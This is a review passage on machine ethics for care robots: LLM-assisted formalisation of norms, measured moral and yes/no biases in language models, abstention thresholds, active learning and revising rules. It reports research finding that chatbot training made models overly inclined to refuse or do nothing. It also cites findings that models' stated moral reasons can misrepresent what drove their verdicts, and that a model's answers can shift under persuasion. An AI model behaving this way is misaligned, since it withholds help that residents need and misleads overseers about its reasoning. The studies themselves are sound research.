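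People can also write the rules themselves and use a language model to help repair them. Calinescu and colleagues had stakeholders start from principles such as autonomy, choose something observable to stand for each (such as a lack of assent), and connect it to what their home-care robot can do. A program then looks for conflicts, which are pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together, and for redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) demonstrates a language model that helps experts resolve these conflicts and redundancies for the same robot.

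Human reviewers can find problems that consistency checks don't detect. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes how academic experts reviewed a care robot's rules and looked for missing ones. One rule covered greetings and privacy at the start of a training session. In the refined version, the robot asks before acting if the user wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm. The old rule did not contradict anything, so someone had to think of this case. The reviewers were experts in logic, software and the ethics of autonomous systems, and care staff might have thought of other cases.

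### Translating written codes

Some norms already exist as written codes, and AI researchers have long tried to turn them into programs. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, trace calls for formal, unambiguous law back to at least 1957, and cite a 1986 direct transcription of legal provisions into Prolog. Later researchers formalised traffic law by hand. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, many used temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events, such as that a car facing a red light must eventually stop before the intersection. Some versions of temporal logic also measure the margin by which a car complies with a rule.

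AXAIS, the Viennese project that Horty is involved in, aims to automate this translation for large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, so that AI systems can process and explain them. According to WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, the project runs from December 2024 to November 2028 and will combine language processing, logic and legal reasoning. The other half of the project, deriving norms from simple decisions, could complement this well, because a code provides many rules at once but leaves some cases open, which decisions can settle.

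Earlier pipelines automated less. *A Computational Framework for Formalizing Rules and Managing Changes in Normative Systems* (Pasetto, 2022) translates contracts about natural resources into a logic of obligations with exceptions. The method is interactive and automates at least the routine steps, such as extracting information from the fixed parts of a standard contract. Pasetto also developed a separate logic for gradable adjectives, which apply to a greater or lesser degree.

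Vague words such as "serious" and "promptly" are a problem for every translator. Suppose a nursing code requires staff to report any serious deterioration promptly. A translator can keep the terms and write `report_promptly if serious_deterioration`, but the robot then has no way to determine what counts as serious. Or the translator can replace "promptly" with "within ten minutes", which a robot can follow but is not in the code. Because a language model can suggest a number immediately, it is easy to overlook that choosing one is a normative decision.

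In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) address another problem: traffic rules leave out what every driver knows. They instruct a model to identify who may or may not do what, describe the whole scene in words, translate it into Prolog, and add a short explanation. One rule forbids drivers to use the oncoming lane when overtaking on a road with a solid white line. When translating this rule into Prolog, the model added conditions that the text only implies, such as that the two lanes are next to each other.

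Twenty rules from German court decisions about solid white lines served as the test set, and GPT-4.1 did the translating:

| Method | Worked examples in the instructions | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages | None | 15 of 20 |
| Direct translation from ordinary language | 19 | 12 of 20 |
| Direct translation from simplified, regular English | 19 | 11 of 20 |

The four-stage method did best, though by only three rules, and it had no examples to copy. One rule in four was still wrong, which is far too many for a car. Judges had also done some of the hardest work, because each test rule is an interpretation that a court had spelled out. The model also received a list of 60 terms from existing hand-written translations. It could invent new terms, and the researchers leave checking these to future work. If one rule uses "crosses the line" and another "drives over the line", a reasoner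 treats them as unrelated.

The background facts need checking too. For the overtaking rule, the model inferred that roads with a solid white line have at least one lane in each direction. This is false of some one-way roads, where solid lines separate lanes or mark the edge. The error is harmless here because the finished rule separately requires an oncoming lane, but a rule that relied on the inference could forbid lawful driving.

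### When exceptions have exceptions

Even exceptions that a text states openly can go wrong in translation. The rule about the curtains, from an earlier section, has an exception to its exception: the robot opens them on request, unless the resident is undressed, unless she is highly distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* points out that earlier translations read "unless" as "or", and that this fails when exceptions pile up. There are two ways of doing it, and they give different results:

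| Resident who asks for open curtains | Intended | "Open, or undressed, or distressed" | "Open or undressed" and "open or distressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed, calm | Open | Must open | Must open |
| Dressed, highly distressed | Open | Either | Must open |
| Undressed, calm | Keep closed | Either | Must open |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Open | Either | Either |

Neither version matches the intended rule, and the second makes the robot expose a calm, undressed resident. The paper solves this by writing the rule as a chain of conditions, each with its own action.

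Language models also have trouble with such chains. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) calls this failure "exception chain collapse" in its subtitle. The paper therefore uses a model to read legislation and write the rules, and a solver to apply them. The model must cite the passage behind each rule, and the system checks that the passage exists. This helps a lawyer find the source quickly, but the model can cite a real passage and still translate it incorrectly.

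*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) checks translations by turning a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again. If the two logical versions are not equivalent, the system tries to find and repair the stage that failed. One of the paper's test sets contains 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code. The paper cites evidence that models add assumptions that the legal text does not contain.

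However, a round trip can miss an omission. If the first translation drops "unless she is highly distressed", the English version also lacks the exception, and the second translation will agree with the first. Someone has to compare the new English text with the original to notice the loss. The paper also describes a test of whether texts imply each other, which could catch the omission.

### Nine translations of the same law

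Without an expert translation for comparison, disagreement between models can show where a text is unclear. Suppose a care home's code requires staff to report a refusal that is "dangerous or repeated and unexplained". One model may read this as dangerous, or both repeated and unexplained. Another may read it as unexplained, and either dangerous or repeated. A solver can check all eight combinations of the three conditions and find that the readings differ only when a refusal is dangerous and the resident has explained it. Mr Osei's refusal is such a case, so a manager can be asked whether staff should report it rather than how to group the words in the rule.

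Vernie and Grabmair used nine leading language models to translate ten provisions of EU law into formal rules. A solver found the cases on which two translations disagreed, and another model turned a selection of them into short scenarios for legal experts. Translations with very similar structures still disagreed on many cases, so a reviewer who compares only structure could miss important differences.

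Some disagreements were about the law itself. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a law enforcement system that uses biometric data to sort people by race, and legal commentators are also divided. Picking the majority's translation here would hide a question that courts have to settle. Models that agree may also be wrong, because they may share a mistake or one of the moral biases researchers have measured in them. The method also relies on a language model to decide which parts of two translations mean the same thing, and the researchers could not measure how often it is right.

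Direct comparisons with rules written by experts remain rare. Vernie and Grabmair mention one from 2026, in which Graus measured how often decision models written by language models reached the same result as one written by people. They also report that in work by Nguyen and colleagues on the EU's data protection law, most failures came from how the models divided the law into concepts, and fewer came from logical errors. If this is typical, checking the rules with a solver will miss most failures.

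### Whether models notice what matters

All these systems depend on the model including the relevant considerations in its draft. The best recent evidence that models can do this is in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), which reused MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When models wrote ordinary analyses, they covered only about 60–75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write the lists, as the philosophers had.

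On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 contained 83.6%, 88.0% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points. In a further comparison, the models had 5,748 points that the philosophers lacked, and the philosophers had 2,542 that were missing from the models' lists. These results are encouraging for a pipeline, because its first stage needs a list of considerations. They also suggest that designers should ask for the list directly instead of extracting it from an essay.

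Surprisingly, LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be because most of the points are common knowledge, or because the language model that judged whether two points matched was too lenient, which would also make weak and strong models look alike. The percentage also doesn't penalise long lists, and some of the 5,748 additional points may be considerations that a philosopher left out on purpose.

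In experiments by Kilov and colleagues, including Lazar, several models did worse than ordinary people when irrelevant details surrounded the relevant ones. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The two sets of results are compatible, since a model may encode the fact that trouble swallowing matters and still miss a cough in a note about soup and football.

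Filling gaps may be harder for models than listing considerations. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether openly available models could turn a value such as loyalty into a precept for a particular situation and judge the likely consequences of actions against it. Performance varied considerably, and the models were weakest at abductive reasoning, which looks for a premise that would explain or support a conclusion. A pipeline needs this kind of reasoning whenever the reasoner reports that something is missing.

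### Whether the stated reasons drive the verdict

A model may give good reasons for a verdict it reached in some other way. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which models' step-by-step explanations misrepresented what had caused their answers. They put six well-known dilemmas to 13 models and had another model classify the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles.

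About 86% of the answers were at the two highest stages, compared with about 20% for human adults. The models' reasons were mostly consistent with their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered typical of a lower stage. The researchers conclude that training may have taught models to sound morally mature.

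The mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kohlberg assigned stages to reasons, and people at any stage can support either choice in his dilemmas. A choice therefore probably has no stage. But the association of 0.61 does not show that the reasons caused the choices, since a model could produce a choice first and then a reason that fits it.

A better test is to change the reasoning and see how the answer changes. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) did this in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, using six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios. When the models reasoned in four set steps and could use any ethical theory, they gave the expected answer 60.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 53.4% when they had to use a single theory. With free-form answers, it was about 54% whether or not they were limited to one theory. The form of the written reasoning therefore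 affects the answer, but this does not show that any particular reason decided any particular case.

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, seem to contradict this. They tested 12 open models on four datasets and found that instructions setting out a moral structure consistently improved accuracy. However, they paired each theory with a list of values, and the largest gains came from particular combinations, such as care ethics with a list of universal human values. Huang and colleagues averaged over five theories, including one based on bargaining between self-interested people, which suits few everyday cases. A designer who wants to prescribe a theory should first test it on cases from the care home.

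When free to choose, the models rarely kept to one theory. In a larger experiment with three models, the leading theory changed in 55.4–57.7% of the moves from one step to the next, compared with 80% if a model picked one of the five theories at random each time. Another model divided 100 points among the five theories at each step, and the leading theory most often received only about 35, so a fairly small shift in emphasis could count as a change. Answers with unstable reasoning were 1.29 times as likely to change under persuasion. A resident's relative might therefore be able to persuade a robot not to raise an alert.

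A pipeline partly avoids the problem of insincere reasons, because the reasoner computes the verdict from the written facts and rules alone. But the model still writes the facts. If training has biased it against overriding people, it might describe the harm to Mr Osei as slight, and that bias would then appear in the proof as a medical fact.

### How models store moral distinctions

Researchers have also looked inside models. A language model represents a sentence as long lists of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the sentence from these numbers, such as whether the sentence is about unfairness. If the probe succeeds, the numbers contain information about that property.

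Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each probe yields a direction in the model's internal activations. The six directions would be identical if the model represented only that a sentence is about morality, and at right angles if it represented the concerns as unrelated. Their average similarity was 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The model therefore seems to represent the concerns as distinct but with something in common.

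Probes for dilemmas between two concerns, such as care versus authority, were 94.2% accurate on average. The direction for a dilemma lay partly between the directions for its two concerns, but most of it was specific to the conflict. This is promising for extraction, because a model has to distinguish harm from disrespect before it can write separate rules about them.

The evidence comes from small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and from only 32 pairs of training sentences per concern. Another language model wrote these sentences. Psychologists often group the six concerns into those that protect individuals and those that bind groups. The probes showed no sign of this grouping, but with only six concerns, the statistical test could not have reached the usual significance level whatever the result.

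A probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the model's internal numbers while it writes, which is called steering. Huang and colleagues first located information about ethical theories near layer 63 of 81 in a Llama model and layer 17 of 81 in a Qwen model. Steering then strengthened the link between consistent reasoning and accuracy in Qwen but eliminated it in Llama. They estimate that steering could reduce changes of ethical theory by at most 6.7–8.9%. A care home that wanted a robot to reason consistently about refusals would gain little from steering, and would have to test it again whenever it changed models.

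## Detecting and correcting biased or incomplete knowledge

Suppose the staff of a care home notice that their robot alerts the nurse too rarely when residents refuse medicine. The robot may have learned from people who care too little about missed doses, or it may have learned nothing about the medicines in question and stay silent because its designers made silence the default. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the corrections differ. More judgments from the same people could fill a gap about medicines, but if the problem is those people's indifference, more of their judgments would only make the robot copy it more exactly.

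Biased knowledge leads to wrong answers that lean in one direction. Incomplete knowledge doesn't support any answer in some situations, though the program may give one anyway. A weighted sum, for example, returns a score for any list of numbers, even one unlike every case in its training data. With Horty's reason model, a program can detect that no precedent settles a case, so gaps in its knowledge are much easier to find.

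### How bias gets in

The choice of judges can introduce bias before anyone has judged a case. Zhong and colleagues sort the field's datasets of judgments into those from experts and those from the general public. Neither category is specific to the residents whose refusals a care robot will deal with. A care home that surveys its own residents on a tablet will still hear mostly from those with good eyesight.

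The wording of the question matters too. "Should the robot report the resident?" suggests that she has done something wrong, while "Should the robot let the nurse know?" suggests help.

Researchers may then discard answers when too few people agree. Suppose five people judge each case, four from a large group A and one from a small group B, and the project keeps only cases where at least four of the five agree. If the members of A split evenly, the case is dropped. If all four agree and the member of B dissents, the case is kept with A's verdict, and the dissent looks like a mistake. The filter therefore removes disputes within A and hides disputes between the groups. If the test cases pass through the same filter, a high score does not measure how well the machine handles disputed cases.

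Even with every answer kept, the method of counting can decide the result. Suppose a home's policy is to alert the nurse only if the missed dose is harmful and the resident is confused. Three nurses judge one refusal:

| | Harmful? | Confused? | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carl | Yes | No | No |
| Dina | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

A robot that learns the facts by majority vote and then applies the policy will send the alert, but one that learns the verdict by majority vote will not. Philosophers call this conflict the discursive dilemma, and it arises even though none of the three nurses has made a mistake in reasoning. Designers who collect judgments about both the facts and the verdict have to choose which majority to follow.

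### Reweighting the judges

Reweighting is a standard statistical remedy for bias from an unbalanced group of judges. It gives each person a weight equal to their group's desired share divided by its actual share. Suppose 100 people judge whether the robot may enter bedrooms at night to check on residents. Eighty come from group A, of whom 70% approve, and 20 come from group B, of whom 30% approve. If the two groups should count equally, each person in A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each person in B gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

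`Raw approval: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%`

`Approval with equal groups: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%`

The weighted result is a tie instead of a clear majority. It is also less reliable, because each member of B now counts four times as much as a member of A. If two members of B change their minds, the result moves by five points instead of two. Recruiting more people from B would be better. It would also help if the 20 who answered are unusual members of their group, which weighting cannot correct.

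Reweighting requires a target, and the survey cannot supply one. With the same answers, approval depends entirely on whose views the result should represent:

| Population | Share of A | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The people who answered | 80% | 62% |
| The whole country | 65% | 56% |
| Both groups equally | 50% | 50% |
| The residents of this home | 25% | 40% |

There are arguments for several of these rows. The residents have to live with the robot, the country pays for much of their care and makes the law, and equal weights protect a small group from losing every vote. Someone also chose to divide people into A and B, perhaps by religion, and dividing them by age might give a different answer. In this example it may be best not to average at all, since each resident can decide about her own bedroom.

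Replacing the public with experts doesn't settle whose judgment should count either. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, professional philosophers also answered the new scenarios, and their answers were rated no better than laypeople's on any of the five tasks. The raters were laypeople too, so the philosophers may have been no more skilled, or the raters may have failed to notice the difference. As critics of Delphi pointed out, a prejudice that nearly everyone shares would remain under any choice of weights.

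### Amplified biases in language models

Language models can have biases that are weak or absent in people. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder published four experiments on this in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), they began by giving 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems to 285 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

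In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Omission bias is a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models chose to help others 99.25% of the time when helping meant carrying on as before, but about half the time when it required a change of course. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

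A bias towards inaction would make a care robot's default setting unreasonably important. The model would tend not to send an alert if it had to decide whether to send one, but it would tend to let the alert go out if the system prepared it automatically and the model had to decide whether to cancel it.

The models also tended to answer "no". The researchers asked about both an action and its opposite, so that a consistent person who said "yes" to one would say "no" to the other. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two forms, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

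Dolan also describes the final experiment, which compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version with only basic training on text showed neither bias strongly, and neither did one that researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed both. This suggests that training a chatbot to behave well introduced the biases, though the evidence comes from one family of models. Such training would also explain why the developers missed them, since a cautious "no" looks sensible to someone who rates one answer at a time.

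Omission bias and the tendency to say "no" call for different treatment. No moral theory makes the right action depend on whether it is expressed as "yes" or "no". But many people hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a designer who removes all omission bias takes a side in a philosophical dispute. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that balancing the training data can help with social biases, but correcting cognitive biases requires deciding which ones to keep.

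### Separating the answer from the form of the question

A tendency to say "no" could have several causes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that replacing neutral options labelled A and B with "yes" and "no" increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203% in English, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. The study did not focus on ethics. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that in moral tasks, changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' judgments. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences do not hold up.

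The most detailed test so far comes from Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, who ran 1.35 million trials with ten recent models and 20 dilemmas. The basic method can be shown with the care robot. Suppose a model answers "yes" 30% of the time to "Do you approve of alerting the nurse?" and 20% of the time to "Do you oppose alerting the nurse?" Its support for the alert is 30% on the first wording and 80% on the second. Huang splits such results into two parts:

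`Stance = 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1`

`Bias = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5`

Both values range from −1 to 1. The model slightly favours the alert, but its bias towards answering "no" is five times as strong as that preference. Anyone who asked only the first question would conclude that the model opposed the alert.

Huang also reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no" to separate a preference for the word from a preference for its position. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the option printed last accounted for the other −0.21.

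On the usual test with two opposite questions, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost free of bias, at −0.08. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, however, the model tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a strength of 0.42. Each of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias. The exact sizes of these biases are uncertain because the main results rest on only 18 dilemmas, however many times the models answered them.

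More reasoning reduced the apparent bias of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.70, but in Sonnet 4.6 it removed the effect of position and left the effect of the word. Avoiding fixed answers worked better. Huang had models state their decision in their own words, then had two other models classify each statement. These two agreed on 99.3% of the statements and never assigned one to opposite sides. A care robot could use the same method, but it would need a second model call for each refusal.

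### People, languages and cultures

Some biases concern the people involved in a dilemma. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials on dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, and found significant biases in all nine. The direction of the biases depended on the model and the dilemma, and open models showed stronger preferences for marginalised groups. A designer therefore can't apply the same correction to every model.

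The language of the question also affects the model's verdict. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found that models' moral reasoning varied between languages and did not simply impose English norms on all of them. This made the effect look fairly harmless in 2024, but a model's reasoning can vary between languages without matching that of the people who speak them.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, checked for such a match in 13 open models. For one of their datasets, speakers of six languages had judged dilemmas in their own language. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with the majority verdict in each language, using F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

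| Language | F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Poor translation cannot explain this, since nobody translated these judgments. Part of the gap could come from disagreement among the judges, because a majority verdict is harder to predict when people are more divided. But models also did slightly better in English than in Chinese on dilemmas that Chinese annotators had judged. In one model whose explanations the researchers analysed, utilitarian reasoning dominated in every language except Hindi. The verdicts changed with the language but did not reliably reflect its speakers' values. A home with Hindi-speaking residents should therefore not rely on test results in English.

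### How gaps arise

The data may lack a feature that matters. Suppose a robot records a refusal whenever a resident does not respond to a reminder, and one resident, Mr Osei, does not respond because he has taken out his hearing aid. The features do not include hearing, so the robot learns to treat his silence as a decision. Collecting more records would not correct this error, because they would lack the same feature.

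A system that can identify what information it lacks can request it. Kilov and colleagues also tested this ability. With published scenarios, four of the six models were significantly better than the public at identifying what else one would need to know. With the new scenarios, only Gemini 1.5 Flash was significantly better, and it was also one of the three models that did worse than the public at finding the features that mattered. A system may therefore be good at identifying missing information and still overlook important features of the case it was given.

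A model can also fail to use a consideration that is available to it. In Zhu and Lazar's test, the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B produced lists containing 86.2% of the philosophers' points, but scored only 53.5% when it analysed the same dilemmas freely. Training on more text would be the wrong response to this gap.

Other gaps arise because some cases are rare. If one refusal in 2,000 happens because the resident is having a stroke and cannot swallow, there is a 61% chance that 1,000 refusal records contain no such case. If they contain none, the robot will probably treat the first one it encounters as an ordinary refusal.

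Knowledge that was once complete can also go out of date. The home might switch to a slow-release tablet, which would make a late dose less harmful, or a resident's dementia might progress. If the robot depends on a language model that another company hosts, the model may change too. Huang documents a model whose behaviour changed while its name stayed the same.

### Tests for bias and gaps

Designers hold some judged cases out of training, then compare the machine's verdicts on them with the judges'. Held-out cases chosen at random show whether the machine has merely memorised its examples, but they come from the same judges and period as the training cases. Holding out all the cases from one care home, or from the latest three months, better tests whether the knowledge applies in other places or later periods. The number of cases also matters, because a robot that makes no errors in 100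 held-out cases could still have a true error rate of about 3%.

The answers that designers test against may themselves be faulty. MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas, requires the philosophers' scoring criteria to be general, but Zhu and Lazar, who reused the collection, found that 44% of the human rubrics were not. When they rewrote these rubrics, models' scores for the same answers rose by 18.4 points on average.

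In a paired-case test, two cases differ in a single feature, and the tester checks whether the verdict changes as it should. Changing the name from Mrs Smith to Mrs Sharma should not change the verdict. Increasing the harm from slight to severe should not make an alert less likely. It is sometimes hard to tell in advance whether a feature should affect the verdict. A verdict that changes with the resident's age may reflect prejudice, or the fact that the drug is more dangerous for older people. The tester can find out which by stating the danger explicitly in both versions.

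A program can check for contradictions by comparing every pair of judged cases (124,750 pairs for 500 cases). It looks for identical descriptions with different verdicts, and for cases where more harm led to a weaker response. Each contradiction means that a verdict is wrong or a feature is missing, but the check would miss a prejudice applied consistently. A similar check on rules would find contradictions in GenEth's driving principle, which often preferred each of two actions to the other.

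**Coverage counts.** Coverage is the share of situations a system may meet for which its knowledge gives a supported answer. A simple way to estimate it is to count judged cases for each combination of features. In this invented example, a home has 1,000 judged refusals:

| Harm from missing the dose | Resident is competent | Resident is confused |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 520 | 210 |
| Moderate | 160 | 80 |
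| Severe | 27 | 3 |

If the designers require at least ten cases for a supported answer, the robot covers five of the six combinations and 99.7% of the refusals in the records. But a mistake would be worst in the uncovered combination, so the designers should separately report coverage for severe cases, which is 90%. The counts also depend on which features the table includes. If the designers split the table into day and night, they may find that some of the larger counts include hardly any night-time cases. They also cannot tell from the counts that hearing is missing from the table.

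### Passing cases to a person

When a test reveals a gap in the system's knowledge, the quickest remedy is for the system to estimate how uncertain each verdict is and abstain if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Machine learning researchers call this selective prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes deferring such cases to a human expert or a more powerful model, or collecting more data.

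Suppose a robot would get 70 of 1,000 cases wrong, or 7%. If it refers the 150 cases it is least certain about to experts, those might include 53 of the errors, leaving 17 in the other 850, or 2%. A random 150 would include only about ten errors. The experts would also review 97 cases that the robot would have judged correctly, and at five minutes per case, all 150 would take twelve and a half hours. The experts will make mistakes too, perhaps more than usual, since these cases are hard.

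A threshold should come from data, not from a guess. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets one for general question answering as follows:

1. Collect a calibration set, which consists of cases with known answers.
2. For each possible threshold, calculate the error rate among the cases that the program would answer.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for that rate, to allow for luck.
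4. Choose the most permissive threshold whose limit is below the highest acceptable error rate.

In the example, 17 errors in 850 cases is a rate of 2%, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3%. A home that accepts an error rate of at most 2% would therefore have to refer more than 150 cases. The method works only if future cases resemble the calibration set. In ethics, an "error" is a disagreement with whoever supplied the answers, so the guarantee covers only agreement with those people.

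Language models already have something like a confidence threshold for answering. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The task did not involve ethics, but the result shows why designers should set the threshold themselves. In the earlier curtain example, the robot needed to be more than 91% sure that the resident was dressed, a higher threshold than GPT-4o's.

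Evidence from moral tasks suggests that models abstain too rarely by default. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models expressed indecision about which patient should get a kidney much less often than people did. In Huang's experiment with free-form answers, both classifying models found a clear decision in 97.5% of the responses, although the dilemmas were difficult. Huang recommends that systems escalate the few responses without a clear decision rather than force an answer.

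Confidence alone is a poor signal for moral questions. A model may be 95% sure that most people would approve of an action when only 55% would, so the robot needs a second threshold for how divided people are. Abstention does little about bias, since a model that has learned a prejudice from thousands of consistent examples will apply it with high confidence. It may also make some people wait more often than others. For example, if the robot is least certain about residents who speak Hindi, they will wait for a nurse most often.

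### Choosing which case to ask about next

A system can learn more from each expert answer by asking about the most informative cases, a method called active learning. Suppose a robot must learn how much harm, on a scale from 1 to 100, justifies an alert about a competent resident. It first asks a nurse about a harm of 50. If she wants an alert, her threshold is 50 or lower, and the robot asks about 25. Seven questions chosen this way are enough to find her exact threshold, whereas seven random questions would leave about 22 possible levels on average.

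One careless answer can lead the robot to the wrong threshold. Suppose her real threshold is 40, but she mistakenly says no to an alert on the first question. The robot then asks only about higher levels, she says yes every time, and it settles on 51. Random questions would probably have included one that exposed the mistake. A simple precaution is to repeat an early question later in a different form.

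Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examined such problems in simulations. They compared choosing questions at random with two kinds of active learning. One selects the case closest to the boundary between the program's predicted answers. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks many sets of preferences that could explain the answers so far and selects a case for which they predict different answers.

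| Problem in the simulated person | Result |
|---|---|
| Preferences change after the first few questions | With few features, the Bayesian method recovered and beat random questions. With many features and a drastic change, both methods did about as well as random questions or worse. |
| The person reasons in a way the program cannot represent, such as with a decision tree instead of a weighted sum | If the mismatch was large, active learning gave no advantage. |
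| Answers vary most when two options are nearly equal | The Bayesian method was still more efficient. |
| The preferences themselves vary from one answer to the next | Active learning was more efficient only if the variation was small. |

The people were simulated, so the results show when active learning can fail but not how often it fails with nurses. But the conditions are realistic, because studies of kidney allocation have found that people change their answers and use rules of thumb.

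An informative question may also be unimportant. A robot could use its whole allowance of questions on residents who refuse vitamin pills because it is most uncertain about those cases. Designers can instead rank cases by multiplying the uncertainty by how often a case occurs and how bad a mistake would be. In the table above, this would move severe refusals by confused residents to the top. Designers should still keep a random sample of cases for testing, because hard cases chosen by the program would give a misleading estimate of its error rate.

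### Revising a rule without losing sound ones

An expert's answer may show that a rule is wrong. Suppose the robot alerts the nurse whenever a refusal could cause serious harm. Mrs Novak, who is receiving palliative care, refuses an antibiotic, and the nurse says that the robot should not have called her. The designers first check the facts, since the fault may lie in the harm score. If the facts are right, they draft several revisions and run each one on 60 earlier cases that the old rule got right. The figures are invented:

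| Revision | Mrs Novak's case | Earlier cases now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule | Correct | 30 |
| Add "unless she is receiving palliative care" | Correct | 4 |
| Add "unless she is Mrs Novak" | Correct | 0 |
| Add "unless she has made an informed decision against this medicine" | Correct | 0 |

Deleting the rule would lose far too much. The exception for residents in palliative care is too broad, perhaps because some of them refused pain relief while confused. The last two revisions fit every case equally well, so the designers need a new case to choose between them. They can ask the nurse about another resident who made the same kind of decision, and about Mrs Novak refusing a different medicine.

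Before installing the new rule, they should also list every combination of features whose verdict has changed and have a nurse approve the list. This catches side effects in situations that no earlier case covers. If the revision still causes problems, they can restore the old version.

A neural network has no separate rules to edit, but designers can correct it with further training, as Delphi's creators did. This can unintentionally change any of the network's other answers, so designers have to repeat all their tests each time.

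### Rules that learning may not override

Designers can protect a few rules from revision by the learning program and check new knowledge against them before storing it. Olson and Forbus did this to resist bad teachers, and it worked much better for prohibitions than for the duty to help. Designers can also check each verdict against the protected rules just before the robot acts. This also catches bad verdicts that follow from individually harmless rules, which a check on new knowledge could miss.

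A fixed rule blocks good corrections as well as bad ones. Suppose a robot has a fixed rule never to enter an occupied bathroom, so it stays outside when it hears a resident fall in the shower. Even if nurses judged fifty such cases and said each time that the robot should have gone in, the learning program could not add the exception.

Fixed rules therefore need a separate procedure for changing them, such as a vote by the home's ethics committee. When the robot's learned verdict differs from a rule, the robot can help by obeying the rule, calling a nurse, and recording the case. If the nurses agree with the learned verdict in nearly all of these cases, the committee has good reason to amend the rule.
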